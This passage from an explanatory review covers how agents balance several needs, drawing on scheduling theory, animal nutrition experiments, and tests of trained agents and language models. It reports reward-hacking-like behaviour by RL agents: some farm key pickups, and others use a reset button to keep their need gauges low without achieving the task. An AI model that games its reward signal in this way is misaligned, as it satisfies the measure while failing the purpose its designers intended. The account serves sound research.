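Blackwell's proof also provides a general method for choosing each move. The player measures how far its average scores lie outside the target set and uses those distances as weights. Walton and Xu prove that max-weight is an instance of this method, with the backlogs as the weights. Backlog control therefore uses a weighted sum at each step, but it avoids the permanent neglect that fixed weights can cause because a need's weight grows for as long as demand exceeds service.

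Walton and Xu's result holds even if an adversary changes the demands over time, provided the expected demands at each step stay within what the agent could serve. Backlog divided by time then shrinks at least as fast as 1 divided by the square root of time, and faster if the agent has spare capacity. The result doesn't cover an adversary who controls the services. If a rival occupies the only river every day, the animal can't get water no matter what it remembers, and Blackwell's condition fails because no response to the rival would get it water.

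### Limits on the longest wait

A bounded backlog limits how much unmet demand a need can accumulate, but small needs can still go unserved for a long time. Suppose the total backlog never exceeds 12 units. A need that demands 4 units a day can then go unserved for about 3 days at most, while one that demands 0.1 units a day can go unserved for about 120. Backlog control tends to produce such waits because a small demand takes a long time to build up a backlog large enough to compete with the others.

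If waiting does harm, the designer can give the need an artificial backlog that counts time. If the agent should serve the need once every k steps on average, the count rises by 1/k each step and falls by 1 each time the agent serves it. If the count never exceeds C, the need never waits longer than about C × k steps. Georgiadis and colleagues describe the same device, a virtual queue, as a way to turn limits on quantities such as average power use into backlogs.

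Strict limits on how long each need can wait can be impossible to meet together, even when the agent has time to spare. Suppose need A requires service at least once in every 2 steps, B once in every 3 and C once in every 100. Together they require only 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/100 ≈ 84% of the agent's steps. But if C gets a step, A must have the steps just before and just after it, which leaves three steps in a row without B. The agent therefore can't serve C without breaking the limit for A or B.

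Taking turns strictly limits how long each need waits, without any calculation. With n needs, each gets every nth step, so the agent has to remember only whose turn is next. But a need with a large demand gets no more turns than one with a small demand, so its backlog may grow without limit even when a different schedule would have let the agent keep up.

An agent that relies on the levels of its stores as its memory also can't track unmet demand once a store is empty. If the food store ran out yesterday and the water store ten days ago, both are now at zero, and a rule based only on levels treats them as equally urgent. For needs that an agent can survive leaving unmet for a while, such as maintenance on a robot, the designer can keep a separate backlog that continues to grow after the level reaches zero.

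## Which rules do animals and people appear to follow?

A designer can choose an agent's aggregation rule, but biologists have to infer an animal's rule from its behavior. They learn little from the feeding of an animal with a good choice of foods, because it can usually meet all its needs. They learn more when the available foods don't let it meet them all.

Stephen Simpson and David Raubenheimer developed a method called nutritional geometry to study such cases. Researchers first let animals choose freely among foods to find their intake target, the amount of each nutrient they eat when given the choice. They then give each animal a single food with a fixed ratio of nutrients. The animal controls how much it eats but not the ratio, so on a graph of the nutrients eaten, its intake follows a straight line from zero, called a rail. If the rail misses the target, the animal has to eat too little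 of one nutrient, too much of another, or both. Eating too much of a nutrient is also harmful, a principle that *Nutrient Balancing by a Wild Browsing Herbivore* calls Bertrand's rule. Biologists call the pattern of where animals stop eating on different foods their rule of compromise.

Suppose an animal's target is 10 units each of protein and carbohydrate, but its only food contains twice as much carbohydrate as protein. The first three patterns in the table are standard in the field.

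| Pattern | Protein and carbohydrate eaten | Protein shortfall | Carbohydrate excess | Rule that predicts it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closest distance | 6, 12 | 4 | 2 | Summed squares |
| Equal distance | 6.7, 13.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 | Minimax |
| No interaction (protein defended) | 10, 20 | 0 | 10 | Lexical priority, protein first |
| No excess | 5, 10 | 5 | 0 | Plain sum of absolute deviations |

At (6, 12), the squared deviations add up to 20. Eating one unit of protein more or less, with the 2 units of carbohydrate that come with it, would raise the sum to 25. Minimax weights shortfall and excess equally and stops where they are equal. The plain sum also weights them equally but stops earlier, at (5, 10), because each unit of protein beyond that brings 2 units of excess carbohydrate.

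Testing an animal on one food is rarely enough to identify its rule. An animal that put carbohydrate first would also stop at (5, 10). On a food with twice as much protein as carbohydrate, that animal would stop at (20, 10), while one using the plain sum would stop at (10, 5).

### Locusts, moths and flies

Morimoto (2023), in *Nutrigonometry IV*, tests for the closest-distance pattern by measuring the angle between two lines from the animal's stopping point, one to zero and the other to the target. The angle is 90° if the animal has stopped as close to the target as its food allows, smaller if it eats more than this, and larger if it eats less. In the example, the angle is 72° for equal distance, 27° for defended protein and 117° for no excess.

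Morimoto applied the test to earlier experiments on two locust species and two moth species. Each pair included a specialist, which eats a narrow range of plants, and a generalist, which eats many. The table shows how many degrees the average angle differed from 90° on foods with different ratios of protein to carbohydrate.

| Species | 1:5 | 1:2 | 1:1 | 2:1 | 5:1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Migratory locust (specialist) | +3 | +6 | +8 | +1 | −10 |
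| Desert locust (generalist) | −24 | −18 | +7 | −23 | −31 |
| African armyworm (specialist) | −42 | −36 | 0 | −6 | −8 |
| Cotton leafworm (generalist) | −23 | −10 | −2 | −13 | −30 |

The migratory locust stays within 10° of the closest-distance prediction, although on three of the five foods the difference is too large to be due to chance. Both generalists overeat on the most unbalanced foods. The armyworm matches the prediction only when its food is balanced or rich in protein. On foods rich in carbohydrate, it departs from the prediction even further than the generalist moth does.

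The pattern can also change within a species. Desert locusts show the closest-distance pattern when they live alone but not when they swarm. *Using nutritional geometry to define the fundamental macronutrient niche* suggests that generalists accept larger excesses because they can expect to find a complementary food later and correct the imbalance. If so, where an animal stops eating depends on what it expects to eat later as well as on its rule for combining needs.

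Fruit flies fit the closest-distance pattern on five of seven foods, but ate less than it predicts on the two with the most carbohydrate. One of those two contained no protein. Summed squares, the plain sum and leximin all predict that a fly on this food eats its usual amount of carbohydrate, since stopping earlier would not reduce its protein shortfall. Yet the flies stopped well short of that amount. Perhaps carbohydrate is worth less to a fly that has no protein to go with it, in which case no rule with a separate penalty for each nutrient would describe the fly correctly.

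### How strongly do animals defend protein?

If an animal gives protein strict priority, diluting the protein in its food makes it eat more of everything else. Nutritional biologists call this protein leverage, and some think it contributes to human obesity, because industrial foods contain less protein.

Two large mouse studies disagreed about it. Solon-Biet and colleagues kept mice on one of 25 diets for life and concluded that they ate more mainly to make up for diluted protein. Hu and colleagues used 29 diets for three months and concluded that mice eat to meet an energy target, which the appeal of fat can override. Simpson, Senior and colleagues (2025), in *Dietary macronutrient content and energy intake in the mouse*, reanalysed both sets of data. They fitted the formula

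food eaten = P × p^L,

where p is protein's share of the energy in the food, P is a constant and L measures the strength of leverage. At L = −1, the mouse eats whatever it takes to keep its protein constant, as under strict priority. At L = 0, it eats the same total whatever the food contains. That is the equal-distance pattern, if one treats fat and carbohydrate as a single nutrient and measures both sides in energy.

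On diets of similar energy density, the estimates of L were −0.07 for Hu's mice and −0.08 for Solon-Biet's, a statistically clear but small effect. Given a choice, mice take about 25% of their energy as protein. With L at −0.08, a mouse moved from that diet to one with 5% protein eats about 14% more. To keep its protein intake constant, it would have to eat five times as much, while the closest-distance rule predicts that it would eat about 20% less than before. The mice therefore nearly follow the equal-distance rule, but give protein slightly more priority.

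The reanalysis is less conclusive about fat, because fat content in Hu's diets rose almost exactly in step with energy density and nobody can separate their effects. Solon-Biet also co-wrote the reanalysis, although the agreement between the two estimates doesn't depend on whose interpretation is right. Other species differ from mice. Simpson and colleagues cite some primates that give protein near-complete priority, and some predators that defend fat more strongly than protein.

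### One pattern, several rules

Even a perfect fit to one of these patterns doesn't identify the aggregation rule, because the same rule can produce different patterns in animals with different metabolisms. Yoshida and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged animal, always rewarding it for reducing the sum of squared deviations, and changed only its metabolism. The animal produced the closest-distance pattern when the two nutrients were independent, equal distance when its body could turn an excess of one nutrient into the other, and no interaction when one nutrient's level stayed constant whatever it ate.

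Unequal weights can have a similar effect. If summed squares counts a squared shortfall twice as heavily as a squared excess, the animal in the first example stops at (6.7, 13.3), exactly as under minimax. A food with 5 units of carbohydrate per unit of protein would separate the two explanations, because the weighted squares predict (2.6, 13.0) and minimax predicts (3.3, 16.7). Unequal weights are plausible. *Evolving Nutritional Strategies in the Presence of Competition* points to a ground beetle whose egg production responds asymmetrically to its intake of protein and fat.

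Whether an animal appears to follow the closest-distance rule also depends on the units. A gram of fat contains about twice as much energy as a gram of protein. If the second nutrient in the example is fat and the researcher measures grams, an animal that stops at (6, 12) fits the rule exactly. If the researcher measures energy, the closest point is about 5.3 grams of protein and 10.6 of fat, and the same animal appears to overeat. The animal's body may not use either scale.

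### Hunger against thirst

Food and water come separately, so an animal that lacks both can choose which to get first. Richman, Ticea and colleagues (2023), in *Neural landscape diffusion resolves conflicts between needs across time*, gave mice that were both hungry and thirsty this choice hundreds of times in a row. Each mouse faced two spouts at the same distance, one for liquid food and one for water. When a certain odour signalled that a reward was available, the mouse's first lick determined whether it got food or water.

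Over 22 sessions with 15 mice, Richman and colleagues found that mice choosing between food and water stayed with one reward for a long run and then suddenly switched. The mice repeated their previous choice more than 90% of the time when hunger and thirst were about equal, and generally more than 80% of the time even when the other need was greater. This behavior doesn't fit lexical priority, under which a mouse would satisfy one need completely before it turned to the other. It doesn't fit minimax either, under which a mouse would serve the worse need until the two were level and then alternate regularly, with some delay because food and water take time to register. Nor were the choices independently random.

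The run lengths fit a constant chance of switching, about 6% per choice, which gives an average run of about 16 choices, with about 4% of runs lasting longer than 50. If the mice had switched whenever the other need was worse by a fixed margin, their runs would have varied less in length.

The thirstier a mouse was relative to its hunger, the more often it chose water, but its last choice predicted its next one better than its needs did. Richman and colleagues measured each need by how much the mouse went on to consume before it stopped, so the measure comes from the mouse's choices. To test the effect of thirst directly, they activated thirst neurons for 10 seconds at a time in mice that were only hungry. The mice often but not always switched to water, and those that did kept drinking for at least 10 seconds after the stimulation ended.

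In one model, the brain's state behaves like a ball in a landscape with one valley for food and another for water. Hunger and thirst reshape the valleys, and noise occasionally knocks the ball from one to the other. The noise also keeps an equally hungry and thirsty animal from getting stuck between food and water, a problem that goes back to Aristotle.

Persistence saves time when food and water are far apart, but these mice did not have to walk between them, so they may have shown a tendency that is useful in the wild but gained them nothing in this task. Random switching makes very long waits rare, but it sets no upper limit on how long a need can go unmet.

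### Do flies have a strict hierarchy?

In *Behavior choices amongst grooming, feeding and courting in Drosophila show contextual flexibility*, Ladd and Simpson (2025) looked for strict priorities among drives in fruit flies. They covered males in dust, starved them or put them with a female, and filmed them for five minutes. Flies with any two of these drives alternated between the two behaviors in short bouts. Dusty, hungry flies typically spent 40–70% of their time grooming and 5–45% feeding.

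When flies have all three drives at once, their behavior looks more like a ranking. They groomed first, only 60% of them fed at all, and none began the wing song that marks courtship. The average feeding bout fell from 13.6 seconds without competing drives to 3.6 seconds. Ladd and Simpson call this a soft hierarchy. Five minutes is too short to show whether the flies would have courted once they were clean and fed. A second strain groomed much more than the first, so the ranking depends partly on genes.

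### Behaviour that fits the drive function

Keramati and Gutkin support their drive function with findings about both reward and choice. Rats work harder for food when they are hungrier, and they press a lever more times for a larger portion. Needs also compete with each other. For example, animals short of calcium have less appetite for phosphorus.

In one experiment, researchers gave animals a signal before each daily injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature. The drop disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day, the signal came without the alcohol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal. They had learned to correct the deviation in advance, and the simulated agent in Keramati and Gutkin's model learned to do the same. In another experiment, thirsty animals learned to peck a key for water in the mouth but not for water delivered straight to the stomach, although both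 eventually quenched their thirst. The model reproduces this by calculating reward from the effect the taste predicts, and satiety from the water's actual effect.

Most of this evidence supports a broad family of rules, in which the penalty for an unmet need grows faster than the need's deviation from its ideal level. All of these rules make food more rewarding to a hungrier animal, whether the penalty is a square, a cube or an exponential. Evidence that thirst lowers the reward of food narrows the options more, because adding up squared deviations doesn't by itself predict that effect.

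In the published reviews of Keramati and Gutkin's paper, one reviewer of the first version doubted that the theory could be falsified, since its results seemed to come from tuning free parameters. The editors raised obesity and drug-taking as apparent counterexamples. After revisions, a reviewer judged that the model made enough quantitative predictions to be testable. Keramati and Gutkin attribute overeating to the extra reward from very tasty food, which makes overeating consistent with the theory but also makes the theory harder to refute.

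### People with two assets to balance

In human studies, researchers can set the aggregation rule and test how well people follow it. Juechems, Balaguer and colleagues (2019), in *A Network for Computing Value Equilibrium in the Human Medial Prefrontal Cortex*, had people in a brain scanner collect two assets over a series of trials. Their pay depended on the smaller total, so a surplus of the other asset was worth nothing.

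Suppose someone has 10 units of one asset and 6 of another, and can add either 5 to the first or 1 to the second. Taking the 5 maximises the sum, while taking the 1 immediately raises the smaller total. With many trials left, the 5 can still be the better choice, because better offers of the second asset may come later. People's choices depended on both the size of the offers and the imbalance between the assets. Activity in one region at the front of the brain tracked the imbalance, and activity in another tracked how much a choice would correct it, rather than the total amount received.

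In *Where does value come from?*, Juechems and Summerfield fit these choices with the homeostatic drive function. Intermediate exponents match best, because large ones would put all the weight on the scarcer asset. They suggest that people have similar setpoints for money, health and moral worth. The experiment can't show this, because its pay scheme gave people a reason to balance their assets. It shows that people can pursue balance when paid to, but not which rule they apply to their own hunger or health.

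### What evolution favours

Even if biologists knew an animal's rule exactly, a designer might not want to copy it. Fruit flies that can choose their food eat about 4 units of carbohydrate per unit of protein, the ratio that, according to Morimoto, maximises the number of eggs a female lays in her life. *Nutritional Trade-Offs in Drosophila melanogaster* puts the best ratio for eggs at about 3 to 1 and finds that flies live longest on diets with even more carbohydrate, which reduce their reproduction. The flies therefore give up some lifespan to lay more eggs. An engineer who copied their setpoints into a machine meant to last would copy that sacrifice too, no matter how well the aggregation rule protected each need.

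## Do trained agents and language models keep their drives in balance?

Biologists have to infer an animal's rule from its behaviour, but the designer of an artificial agent chooses the rule and can check what the agent does with it. If one of the agent's needs still goes unserved, the cause can lie in three places:

- The rule: neglecting the need scores best, so even a perfect agent would do it.
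- The learning: some other behaviour scores better, but training never led the agent to it.
- Drift: the agent serves the need properly for a while and then stops, although nothing in the rule or the situation gives it a reason to.

The plain-sum agent never stopped eating while its drink ran down because its rule was faulty, and a better rule would have fixed this. But an agent that never learned to follow the summed-squares rule won't necessarily do better under minimax.

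### Agents that served one need out of three

Metoyer's experiments are useful here because they include a calculation of how well the agents could have done. In the main puzzle, DoorKey, an agent has 640 steps to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Its three needs run from 0 (fully met) to 1, start at 0.5 and rise by a fixed amount every step. Picking up an object lowers the pick-up need to about zero, and opening or closing a door does the same for the door need. Each new view lowers the exploration need by 0.1. The agent's reward is the fall in the sum of its squared needs, plus up to 1 point for solving the puzzle quickly.

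Some agents never learned to solve the task. They kept picking up the key and dropping it until time ran out, which Metoyer calls farming. The table shows how many agents farmed at each growth rate.

| Rise in each need per step | Steps from 0 to 1 | Agents that farmed |
|---|---|---|
| 1/640 | 640 | 0 of 20 |
| 1/160 | 160 | 0 of 20 |
| 1/80 | 80 | 0 of 10 |
| 1/60 | 60 | 4 of 20 |
| 1/40 | 40 | 18 of 40 |
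| 1/30 | 30 | 18 of 20 |
| 1/20 | 20 | 9 of 10 |

Under an earlier and looser definition, the last row would be 10 of 10, but the tenth agent did solve the puzzle.

At the fastest growth rate, the farmers tried to pick something up 137 to 184 times per episode on average. This kept the pick-up need at an average of 0.10 to 0.33, while the exploration need averaged 0.90 to 0.96 and the door need was at 1.00. By the definition of sacrifice used so far, these agents sacrificed two of their three needs under a rule that heavily penalises large deviations.

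They also scored badly. The reward for needs has a cap of 0.75 per episode, and its worst possible total is −2.25, with all three needs ending at 1. The farmers earned between −1.54 and −1.27. (The script behind these figures missed door openings in each agent's first replayed episode, so they may be slightly off. A later check without that flaw also put the farmers far below the cap.)

### Why the rule was not at fault

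The key that the agents kept dropping opened the door. With the door need at 1, opening the door would have earned them about 1 point immediately, while relieving the pick-up need at a level of 0.2 earned 0.04. Summed squares therefore rewarded relieving the neglected need 25 times as much as relieving the one the agents kept serving.

After the experiments, Metoyer also calculated the return from a good solution on 200 layouts of the puzzle. At every growth rate, each layout had a solution that returned more than 0.75, the most that farming could bring. The margin was smallest at the fastest rate, because the needs climb while the agent walks to the goal. At that rate, the shortest route returned 0.75 or less on 35 of the 200 layouts, but dropping the key and picking it up again once along the way raised the return to at least 0.97 on all of them. The calculation assumes an agent that sees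 the whole puzzle, while the trained agents saw only a seven-by-seven patch in front of them.

Changing the learning method gives more direct evidence. The agents used a common setting that rescales the learning signals in each small batch of experience to the same spread. At a growth rate of 1/40, 27 of 60 agents farmed with this setting on. When it was off, all 60 solved the puzzle and none farmed. Both groups had the same needs, rule and puzzle.

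The setting did help when Metoyer trained agents on the puzzle alone, without any reward for needs. With it on, 11 of 20 agents solved the puzzle, compared with none of 20 with it off.

As a comparison, another group of agents earned a fixed bonus for every pick-up, however many they had already made. All 20 farmed, even with the setting off, and they averaged about 297 pick-ups and 77 points an episode. Solving the puzzle pays at most 1 point and ends the episode, so farming earned them more. The problem was the reward, and a better learner would have farmed at least as much.

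Nobody yet knows why fast-growing needs lead to farming. Metoyer suspected that agents developed the habit of farming before they first found the goal. But when some agents started early training in the room with the goal, 10 of 20 farmed, compared with 9 of 20 without this help. Making the agents less patient didn't change how many farmed either.

I think the form of the reward may be part of the problem. The reward depends on changes in the needs, so the agent gets no further punishment for a need that is stuck at its maximum. At a growth rate of 1/20, the door need reaches 1 within ten steps. For the other 630 steps, the agent could still get a reward by opening the door, but if it seldom does so, it has little chance to learn about that reward.

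Farming didn't last in the second puzzle, KeyCorridor, in which the agent has to unlock a door with a key and then pick up a ball. Metoyer had predicted that 12 of 20 agents would farm at the fastest growth rate, but none did. All 80 agents, across three growth rates and both learning settings, solved the puzzle. Early in training they did pick up the key repeatedly, with a median peak of 28 times an episode at the fastest rate, but by the end they picked it up only once or twice. KeyCorridor was the easier of the two puzzles, so perhaps the agents reached the goal often enough to unlearn the habit.

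### A button that resets every need

Farmers neglected two needs. The agents with the reset action kept every need low, but they did not achieve the purpose the needs were meant to serve. Judged by balance alone, they did very well. Their sum of squared needs averaged between 0.018 and 0.043 over an episode, compared with 0.75 at the start, and they collected 93–96% of the maximum reward available from needs.

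Yet only 2 in 80 of these agents solved DoorKey. The agents' total return there was about 0.7, less than half of what the best route would have earned (at least 1.46). Similarly, in KeyCorridor, none of 20 agents succeeded with the reset, while all 20 did without it.

In most settings, the agents' choices stayed close to random, although one might expect them to overuse the reset. Metoyer suggests an explanation but has not tested it. An agent that picks among its seven actions at random resets its needs about 91 times in 640 steps, which is enough to keep them low. It already gets nearly all the reward available from its needs, so it has little left to learn from them, and it reaches the goal too rarely to learn from that.

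Charging for the reset solved the problem, provided the price was high enough. These agents had needs that grew by 1/160 a step.

| Price of each reset | Agents that solved DoorKey | Typical episode length | Share of steps spent on resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 635 | 6.1% |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 627 | 4.3% |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 35 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 22 | 0.0% |

A penalty of 0.1 on the reset works even though the first reset earns 0.75, because an agent that solves the puzzle relieves its needs along the way, and the reset adds very little to what it would earn anyway. On a simplified version of the puzzle, Metoyer calculated that the best policy stops using the reset once the penalty exceeds about 0.011. The trained agents changed their behaviour somewhere between 0.01 and 0.1. Metoyer had expected only 3 of 20 agents to solve the puzzle at a penalty of 0.1.

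Without the reset, all 20 agents rewarded for their needs solved the puzzle at this growth rate, compared with 11 of 20 agents that got no such reward. With a free reset, only 1 of 20 rewarded agents solved it. A designer who can't stop an agent from tampering with its own gauges may therefore do better to give it no drives.

### One learner for all needs or one for each

If an agent fails to balance its needs because of how it learns, a designer can change the learner and keep the rule for combining drives. Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2023), in *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt in complex changing worlds*, compared two ways to train an agent that has to keep several bodily levels near their setpoints. One agent learned from a single reward that combined all the needs. The other had a separate learner for each need and chose the action with the highest sum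 of the learners' estimates.

The agent with separate learners kept its needs in better balance when its surroundings changed and when it had many needs. It also explored without added randomness, because whichever need was least satisfied drew the agent to places that the other learners would have ignored. All the learners then learned from the visit.

Splitting the learner doesn't have to change the rule. Under summed squares, the fall in the total penalty is the sum of the falls for each need, so each learner can receive its own share. (This doesn't work if the designer takes a root of the total, because the value of serving one need then depends on the others.)

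However, adding up separate estimates can create a new kind of neglect. Suppose an animal has food one step to its left and water one step to its right. The food learner gets 10 points for a meal, the water learner gets 10 for a drink, and the rest learner gets 0.2 for every step the animal stays where it is. The discount factor is 0.9.

| Action | Food learner | Water learner | Rest learner | Total |
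|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the food | 10 | 8.1 | 1.62 | 19.72 |
| Go to the water | 8.1 | 10 | 1.62 | 19.72 |
| Stay | 9 | 9 | 2 | 20 |

The animal stays, and because the numbers are the same on the next step, it stays again and never eats or drinks. Each learner gives "stay" a high score because the score is calculated as if that learner alone will choose the animal's actions from the next step on, which can't be true of all three. The animal gets a return of 2, while eating, drinking and then resting would have given a return of about 19.4.

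Growing hunger and thirst would eventually break the deadlock, but only once a meal and a drink were worth more than 38 points each. A better remedy is to have each learner estimate its future under the choices the whole agent actually makes. If the animal always stays, the food and water learners then score staying at 0, the total for staying drops to 2, and the animal goes to eat.

### Language models with two needs

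Language models can attempt such a task without being trained on it, because a designer can describe the needs in words. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested two small models from 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Each model completed ten runs of 100 steps on each task.

In the task closest to the examples in earlier sections, the model manages two needs, A and B, each with a target level of 100. At every step it reads both levels and replies with two numbers, the amounts to consume for A and for B. Random changes then move the levels up or down by a few units. The model can't remove an excess, but it can consume nothing and wait for the level to fall. It receives a separate reward for each need but no combined reward.

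This task is about as easy as balancing two needs can be, because supplies are unlimited and serving A takes nothing from B. Under every rule compared so far, the best choice is to consume whatever is missing and otherwise wait. One run of GPT-4o mini began this way. When both levels were 6 units short, the model consumed 6 of each. When A was 5 short and B was 2 short, it consumed 5 and 2, and when A was 4 short and B was 4 over, it consumed 4 of A and none of B.

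By step 62 of that run, B was 48 units above its target. The model then mostly waited for a few steps, and the excess fell to 31 units. After that, it began consuming 5 units of B at nearly every step, and B finished 131 units above its target.

Other runs went wrong in different ways:

- GPT-4o mini kept both levels close to target for about 40 steps, then consumed more and more of B until it was over 200 units too high.
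- In another run, the same model raised its consumption of B by 5 units at a time, from 15 to 20 to 25 and eventually to 325. B finished almost 11,000 units over its target, while A stayed within about 10 units of its own.
- Claude 3.5 Haiku used only the amounts 0 and 7 for a long stretch, even when a need was 1 or 2 units short.
- Sometimes a model stopped correcting one need when it drifted from its target, and once this happened to both needs.

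Both models mostly succeeded when they had only one level to maintain. They also had no trouble waiting when that level was too high, so they could handle each part of the task separately.

In another task, the model divided 10 units per step between two needs that had no setpoint. The rewards had diminishing returns, so the best plan was to keep the two totals about equal. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku put all 10 units into A from step 11 onwards and finished with 1,076 units of A and 154 of B. Under a logarithmic utility, one more unit of B at that point would have been worth seven times as much as one more unit of A.

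Pihlakas and Kuriakose also added a sentence to the instructions saying that balancing the totals was beneficial. This helped, but didn't prevent every failure. In one run with the added sentence, GPT-4o mini gave everything to B from step 6 and finished with 125 units of A and 1,105 of B.

### Maximising a total or continuing a pattern

The results look like the corner solutions of a weighted sum, in which one need gets the whole budget. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that training may be responsible, because a model trained on a linear sum of several rewards may learn that concentrating on one objective is good enough. They propose training with concave utilities instead.

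That explanation fits poorly with the details of the runs. Supplies were unlimited in the task with two levels, so a model that had switched to maximising B could have consumed a million units at once. Instead, its consumption rose in steps of 5. The explanation also doesn't account for why a model would balance two needs correctly for 40 steps before its training led it to stop.

In the run where Claude 3.5 Haiku abandoned B, it started by correcting an imbalance but continued the pattern after the correction was no longer needed. At step 3, A was 14 units behind, so giving it more was sensible. The model gave A and B (5, 5), (6, 4), (7, 3) and (8, 2), which brought their totals to 149 and 151. It should then have returned to an even split. Instead, it gave (9, 1) for three steps and (10, 0) for the rest of the run.

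The abstract of a later version of *BioBlue* favours an explanation of this kind, in which models increasingly base their actions on the pattern of their own recent actions rather than on the instructions. It leaves open why the runaway behaviour appears only with several objectives. Milder repetition also appears with a single resource. In a harvesting task, GPT-4o mini was still cycling through harvests of 2, 3 and 4 units near the end of one run, although the stock was at its maximum of 20 and there was no reason to vary the harvest.

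If repetition is the cause, changing the aggregation rule won't help much, because the models had already stopped following their objective. Removing old actions from the text the model reads might help more. These tasks require only the current levels, and Pihlakas and Kuriakose say they included the history mainly to expose weaknesses in how models use it. For needs this simple, a designer could also leave the arithmetic to ordinary code, which would never consume more than the shortfall.

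### How often the models fail

Pihlakas and Kuriakose don't report failure rates. They read the logs by hand, marked where runs went wrong and published selected excerpts. In *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, a post about the work, they and Datta Gupta say that models failed "frequently" at the task with two levels and usually didn't recover, though some runs succeeded to the end.

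Pihlakas and colleagues defend this approach by pointing out that averages hide the failures. If need A is 200 units over its target in one run and need B is 200 over in another, averaging the runs puts both needs 100 over, which looks balanced. Failures also begin at different steps in different runs, so averaging makes them look like a slow decline.

These are good reasons not to average the levels, but one could still set a limit in advance, such as 20 units from the target, and count a run as failed if either need ends beyond it. Hand labels are more open to bias than a fixed limit, because a reader who expects runaway behaviour may see it in an ordinary fluctuation. Even a careful count would be rough with ten runs per model, since 5 failures out of 10 would be compatible with a true rate from 19% to 81%. The logs are public, so others can check.

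There seem to be no published results for newer models on these tasks. The nearest evidence comes from benchmarks of long tasks that involve no needs to balance. *OdysseyArena* (2026) examined 47 failed runs of Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview and found that in 13 of them the model kept repeating invalid actions despite being told they had failed. This resembles the repetition in the older models, but a sample of only failed runs doesn't show how common the problem is.

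*ASIWorld* (2026) tested language-model agents in a simulated world where they have to survive. Most of the agents eventually recovered from mistakes that produced an error message. They were worse at steps that nothing reminded them of, such as fitting a lock after building a shelter, even when the instructions for both were on the same page. Progress counters seemed to keep them on track. A need with a visible gauge may therefore be less likely to be neglected than one the agent has to remember, although the models in *BioBlue* read both gauges at every step and still drifted.

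The needs in *BioBlue* also hardly compete. An agent that has to walk between food and water faces a harder problem, and Pihlakas (2024) built eight grid-world benchmarks for such agents. They cover needs with setpoints, open-ended goals with diminishing returns, resources that run out if an agent takes too much, and sharing with other agents. They are meant to expose failures such as pushing a need far past its setpoint or pursuing one objective while neglecting the rest. According to Pihlakas and Kuriakose, early comparisons on an extended version suggest that language models and standard reinforcement learning may share some weaknesses.

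All of these tests are short compared with the working life of a robot or a long-running assistant. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026), a review of agents that never stop learning, found no study that follows one agent throughout its lifetime as it maintains and revises the trade-offs between its objectives.
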